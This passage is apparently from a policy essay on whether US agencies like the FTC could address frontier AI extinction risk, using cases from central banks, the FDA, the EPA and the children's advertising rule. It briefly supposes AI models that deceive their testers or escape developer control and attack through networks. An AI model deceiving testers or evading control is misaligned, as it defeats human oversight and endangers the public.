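Disclosure would remove much of the conflict over accuracy. A developer could tell users on the chat screen that it limits some answers about weapons, hacking and dangerous biology, and that those answers may be incomplete, without revealing which questions trigger a restriction. The student would then know that a thin answer might be deliberate, and an attacker would learn little he did not already suspect. But users may stop noticing a permanent notice, and the commissioners have not said exactly how prominent it must be. They could solve the problem more simply by extending their cybersecurity exemption to biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and to limits that keep AI agents under human control.

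Disclosure would not protect rivals that agreed to slow down together, because announcing the agreement would give plaintiffs more evidence. Congress would have to change the law. It could exempt agreements on safety tests and on a halt when a model fails, while still forbidding developers to discuss prices or customers. It could also require an official at every meeting, let small developers take part, and make the exemption expire after two years unless legislators renewed it. An independent safety body would have to decide whether a model had failed, since companies could otherwise call a halt whenever it suited them. Until Congress passes such a law, the safest legal course for a developer that wants to slow down is to do so alone and risk losing customers to rivals that carry on.

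## How other agencies with narrow mandates have handled distant, large-scale risks

Central banks, drug regulators and environmental agencies have faced dangers far larger than legislators had in mind when they wrote the agencies' mandates. Some agencies claimed a new power, some looked for a link between the danger and their ordinary work, and others stayed out. These cases show how courts and legislators tend to respond and how long they take, though there are too few to prove which approach is best.

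### Central banks and climate change

A central bank's main job is to keep prices stable, and many central banks also supervise banks and insurers, but limiting global warming is not their job. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told an audience of insurers why he was interested in it anyway. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (Carney, 2015), he said that officials look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about ten when they think about financial stability, but the worst effects of climate change would come later. He warned that once climate change had become a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already be too late".

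Carney described three kinds of financial loss. Storms and floods could damage property, and insurers' yearly weather losses had already risen from about $10 billion in the 1980s to about $50 billion. People harmed by climate change might sue fossil fuel companies decades later, as asbestos victims had sued manufacturers, and the companies' insurers would have to pay. Investors could also lose heavily if governments suddenly tightened climate policy, because the world could burn only a fifth to a third of its proven oil, gas and coal reserves and still keep warming to 2 degrees. A bank supervisor could study these risks without deciding how much warming the world should accept.

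Carney left that decision to elected governments. He also rejected steering finance towards green projects by changing capital rules, which make banks and insurers keep enough money to absorb losses. He thought it was dangerous to use safety rules for another purpose, and preferred to have companies disclose their exposure so investors could judge it.

The Bank of England has kept to roughly that position. In December 2025 its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), updated its guidance in *Enhancing banks' and insurers' approaches to managing climate-related risks* (PRA, 2025). In response to a suggestion that firms should also assess their own effect on the climate, the PRA essentially said that this was not its role, according to the law firm HFW's *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate related risks* (2025).

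The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has gone further in enforcing the same idea. It published a guide in 2020, ran a climate stress test in 2022, and then gave each bank its own deadlines. Banks that missed them received binding orders. In November 2025 the ECB (2025) imposed a penalty of €187,650 on the Spanish bank ABANCA for failing to assess its climate risks properly by the deadline. Three months later the ECB (2026) imposed a penalty of €7,551,050 on Crédit Agricole, about €100,000 for each of the 75 days it was late. The ECB penalised both banks for failing to examine a danger to themselves, not for lending to polluters.

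The US Federal Reserve started from a similar principle. Jerome Powell, then its chair, said in *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"* (Powell, 2023) that the Fed should "stick to our knitting" and would not be a "climate policymaker". But he accepted a narrow duty to make banks manage their material risks, including those from climate change. Later that year, the Fed and two other regulators published climate risk principles for large banks.

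Neither the principles nor the Fed's membership of the international climate network lasted. The Fed joined the Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System in 2020 and announced on January 17, 2025, that it had left because the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's statutory mandate (Federal Reserve, 2025). Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* puts the vote at 5–0 with two abstentions and the network's membership at 144. *Federal Reserve withdraws from global regulatory climate change group* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) notes that the announcement came three days before President Trump took office.

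In October 2025 the three regulators also withdrew their principles. *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (Federal Reserve, 2025) explains that their general safety standards already required banks to deal with all material risks. The regulators also feared that the principles could "distract" banks from other risks, according to Cooley's *Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks*. Critics similarly complain that warnings about extinction from AI distract from other risks.

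Despite what later events might suggest, Carney and Powell both wanted governments to make climate policy and supervisors to make banks prepare for it. Powell noted that, unlike the Fed, the Bank of England and the ECB have a secondary mandate to support the wider economic policies of the UK government and the European Union. But the Fed didn't need a secondary mandate to tell banks to manage their risks, and it still withdrew the guidance. An agency that reads its mandate modestly may satisfy a judge and still have to abandon the work when the government changes.

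Powell was also cautious because he feared that new goals would weaken the case for keeping the Fed independent of politicians. This concern applies less to the FTC, which has little independence left to protect now that the President can remove its commissioners at will.

Central bankers have made some banks better prepared for climate change, but it would be hard to show that they have reduced warming, and Carney never said they would. A consumer agency that made AI developers examine their own rists might likewise improve the companies' safety practices without much affecting the total danger.

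### The Financial Stability Board's letter on frontier AI

Andrew Bailey, Carney's successor at the Bank of England, has applied the same approach to AI. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread between countries. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, but it can't give orders to an AI developer.

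In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published on August 31, 2026, FSB Chair Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system (Bailey, 2026). He asked governments to take steps towards the safe release of advanced models. The FSB said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026).

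Many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could stop all of them at once. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) compares Bailey's warning with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite financial data and repairs take years. If customers stopped trusting their account balances, many would try to withdraw their money. Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines.

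Bailey could give this advice without estimating the chance of extinction or persuading anyone that AI might take over the world. A bank regulator doesn't need to know about superintelligence to recognise a run on the banks. Yet safer model releases and better recovery plans would also help if a developer lost control of an AI system and it attacked through computer networks.

The same link limits what financial officials can do. An engineered pandemic would harm the financial system, but so would almost any disaster, and a bank supervisor who used that argument to regulate biology would soon be in the position Carney wanted to avoid. A model that deceived its testers without threatening a bank would also fall outside financial officials' mandate. Bailey could only ask governments for safeguards on model release, which many governments lack. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work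 on AI & Stablecoins* that by October he was setting out further work on AI.

### The children's advertising rule

The FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising to children is the usual warning against overreach, and is best known for Congress's refusal to fund the agency. But the harm the agency cited was a harm to consumers. Its staff argued that children younger than about eight could not understand that an advertisement was meant to sell them something, and that advertisers were encouraging them to eat sugar that rotted their teeth.

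The proposed remedies were very broad. They would have banned all television advertising aimed at the youngest children, as well as advertisements to older children for the sugary foods that were worst for their teeth. Companies that advertised other sugary foods to older children would have had to pay for messages about nutrition and health. Broadcasters, food companies, toy makers and advertisers all had reason to fight the FTC together.

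In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from basing the rule, or any substantially similar one, on a finding that the advertising was unfair. That ban is still in force. Congress also stopped the agency for years from starting work on any new rule against unfair advertising, and did not formally reauthorise it until 1994.

The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981. Its staff still thought that advertising to young children was a legitimate concern, but they could not find a workable rule. Very few programmes had audiences made up mainly of small children, so a narrow ban would have applied to almost none, while a wider one would have removed advertisements from programmes that many adults watched. In 1990 Congress passed a milder measure, which limited advertising during children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. It gave responsibility for the limits to the Federal Communications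 Commission, which already regulated broadcasters.

The backlash had causes besides children's advertising, because the FTC had also angered funeral directors, used-car dealers and insurers, who all complained to Congress. The agency lost a power it might have used more carefully later. If the FTC tried to license every frontier model under Section 5, Congress might remove all of the agency's authority over AI safety, including its ability to bring the ordinary cases that the law now allows.

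### Tobacco and greenhouse gases

Similar arguments about an old statute can succeed in one Supreme Court case and fail in another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost when it claimed authority over cigarettes after long saying it had none. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said it could regulate greenhouse gases, but later denied having that authority and also lost.

The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, which by law include products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 its commissioner, David Kessler, decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The agency had gathered evidence that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and controlled how much nicotine smokers received. The FDA restricted sales and advertising to protect people under 18, and hoped to halve their tobacco use within seven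 years.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA. The majority accepted that tobacco might be the most serious threat to public health in the United States. But it reasoned that because the FDA had found cigarettes dangerous, the agency's statute would require it to ban them. Congress plainly did not want a ban, because it had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that left cigarettes on sale. The case later became a foundation of the major questions doctrine.

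In 2009 Congress gave the FDA the power it wanted through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which lets the agency review new tobacco products, set standards for existing ones and charge manufacturers for the cost. The Act also forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, which resolved the Court's earlier concern.

An agency's defeat does less harm when others can act. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so nine years was a long time to wait, but the attorneys general of 46 states had already reached a settlement with the largest manufacturers in 1998. It restricted their marketing and required them to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Cigarette prices rose. The share of high school students who smoked fell from about 36% in 1997 to about 20% in 2009, although the FDA had no authority over cigarettes for most of that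 time.

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they endanger public health or welfare. In 1998 the EPA's general counsel concluded that the agency could regulate carbon dioxide under the Act, and the next year a group of organisations petitioned it to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2003 the EPA reversed its position and refused, saying that the Act did not cover climate change and that regulation would be unwise even if it did.

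In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases fitted the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The EPA had relied on the Court's earlier decision that the FDA could not regulate tobacco. The majority found that case different because regulating vehicle emissions would not lead to a ban on cars, and Congress had passed no law that conflicted with the EPA's authority. The agency also couldn't refuse to regulate because the science was uncertain, unless it showed that the uncertainty was too great for it to form a reasoned judgement.

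People worried about AI probably could not use this last point against the FTC. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate once it finds a danger, whereas Section 5 lets the FTC choose its cases, and courts rarely force an agency to sue. The contrast over bans is more useful. If the FTC declared frontier AI itself unfair because it might kill everyone, a judge would wonder how the agency could allow any of it to remain on sale. A case about one leaking test environment would not raise that problem.

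The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and it set its first standards for these gases from vehicles the next year. But when it tried to change how the country generated electricity, the Supreme Court stopped it in *West Virginia v. EPA*. In February 2026 the EPA, under President Trump, repealed the 2009 finding. The FDA's tobacco powers have been more durable, probably because Congress explicitly gave them to the agency.

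### Why agencies neglect what they cannot measure

An agency that has the power to act may not use it. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) explains why. Congress can't watch everything an agency does, so it judges officials by the results it can see, and rewards or punishes them through budgets and hearings. Officials therefore put more effort into goals that outsiders can measure and neglect goals that are hard to measure, especially when the two conflict.

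Biber stresses that this can happen without industry capture, even to honest officials who share all of Congress's aims. His main example is the US Forest Service, which Congress told in 1960 to manage its land for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Logs are much easier to count than rare animals, which are difficult even to find. The agency continued to favour timber, partly because its foresters had trained to produce it and partly because Congress kept asking for more.

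Extinction risk has both features that Biber warns about. Suppose the FTC moved 20 lawyers from fraud cases to frontier AI, and as a result refunds to consumers fell by $30 million and the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. The move would save about 90 lives a year on average. But nobody could observe the change in probability, and senators would ask about the drop in refunds at the next budget hearing.

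Congress can try to resolve a conflict between an agency's missions by splitting the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics said it was too keen on promotion to regulate well. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to what became the Department of Energy.

The split removed the formal conflict, but many of the same people went on regulating the same plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the new agency had been preoccupied with licensing plants and had kept some of the old promotional attitude. Still, it seems unlikely that safety would have been better under the old arrangement. The accident led to stricter training and inspections.

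Congress used the same remedy after the 2008 financial crisis. In 1994 it had told the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, but the Fed did not adopt a broad rule until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Bank supervisors focused mainly on whether banks were sound, and risky mortgages looked profitable until borrowers stopped paying. In 2010 Congress moved most of the supervisors' consumer protection work to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

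The Bureau had obtained about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers by early 2025. That February, its acting director told staff to stop most of their work. An agency with one purpose may pursue it energetically, but it is also easy for a government that dislikes that purpose to single out and shut down.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) helps to explain when splitting an agency is worthwhile. It found that US federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting positions towards the same people. When an agency had to both support and restrain the same people, its staff became unsure of their priorities. FTC staff could face this conflict if the White House wants them to protect American dominance in AI while they investigate the companies responsible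 for it.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to argue the opposite. Conflicting missions confuse officials, but keeping those missions in one agency can still be better if the work needs close coordination. AI safety and consumer protection sometimes need that coordination, for example when both depend on the same test logs.

Biber also describes ways for one agency to correct another without a split. One agency can comment publicly on another's decisions, which he calls acting as a "lobbyist", or it can have the power to block them, which makes it a "regulator". The US Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to having this blocking power when other agencies consult it about projects that might wipe out an endangered species. Congress could require the FTC to consult a safety body before challenging a restriction on dangerous answers. Giving the safety body a veto would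 protect the neglected goal better but also cause more delays and lawsuits.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These agencies had the most success when they treated a large danger as an example of a harm they already dealt with and asked for a limited remedy. The ECB could penalise banks for ignoring a financial risk, and the EPA could regulate car exhaust. The FDA and the FTC were less successful when their legal theories seemed to lead to a ban that Congress did not want. But some agencies were too cautious. The EPA wrongly denied that it had any authority, and the Fed waited too long to use its authority over mortgages.

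AI moves much faster than any of these risks did.

| Agency and risk | Starting point | Later result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB and climate risk | Guide for banks, 2020 | Penalty on ABANCA, 2025 | 5 |
| EPA and greenhouse gases | Petition, 1999 | First vehicle standards, 2010 | 11 |
| FDA and tobacco | FDA rule, 1996 | Statute, 2009 | 13 |
| Federal Reserve and unfair mortgages | Instruction from Congress, 1994 | Broad lending rule, 2008 | 14 |

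A developer could release many new models in even the shortest of these periods. Bailey, by contrast, wrote to the G20 within two months of the July breach because his mandate already covered cyberattacks on banks. That is a good argument for using existing links first, but he produced a letter, and an enforceable rule would have taken anyone much longer.

Only a few companies build frontier models, so AI should be easier to supervise than greenhouse gases, which come from millions of sources. The FTC could send questions to every leading American developer in a day. But partial success is worth less if any one developer could cause the whole disaster. When the EPA cuts emissions from American cars, the climate benefits somewhat even if other countries do nothing. If regulators made five of six AI developers careful, the sixth could still lose control of a model that then killed everyone.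 Regulating the other five would have made that disaster less likely, perhaps much less likely, without making it any less severe.

The greatest difference is that no one could correct a mistake that led to extinction, whereas people could correct most of the earlier ones. Congress could overrule the tobacco decision, and the Fed could write a lending rule after the crash, although neither could undo the deaths or the lost homes. Climate change is harder to reverse, but it develops over decades, so governments have repeated chances to respond.

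This makes waiting for a perfect mandate more dangerous with AI than it was with tobacco. Overreach is still dangerous too, because an agency that loses its powers over a hopeless case won't have them when a good case comes along. The 1980 ban on the children's advertising rule has lasted 46 years. An official who takes extinction seriously therefore has a particular reason to choose cases that a court will uphold, and to ask Congress early for any power existing law doesn't provide.
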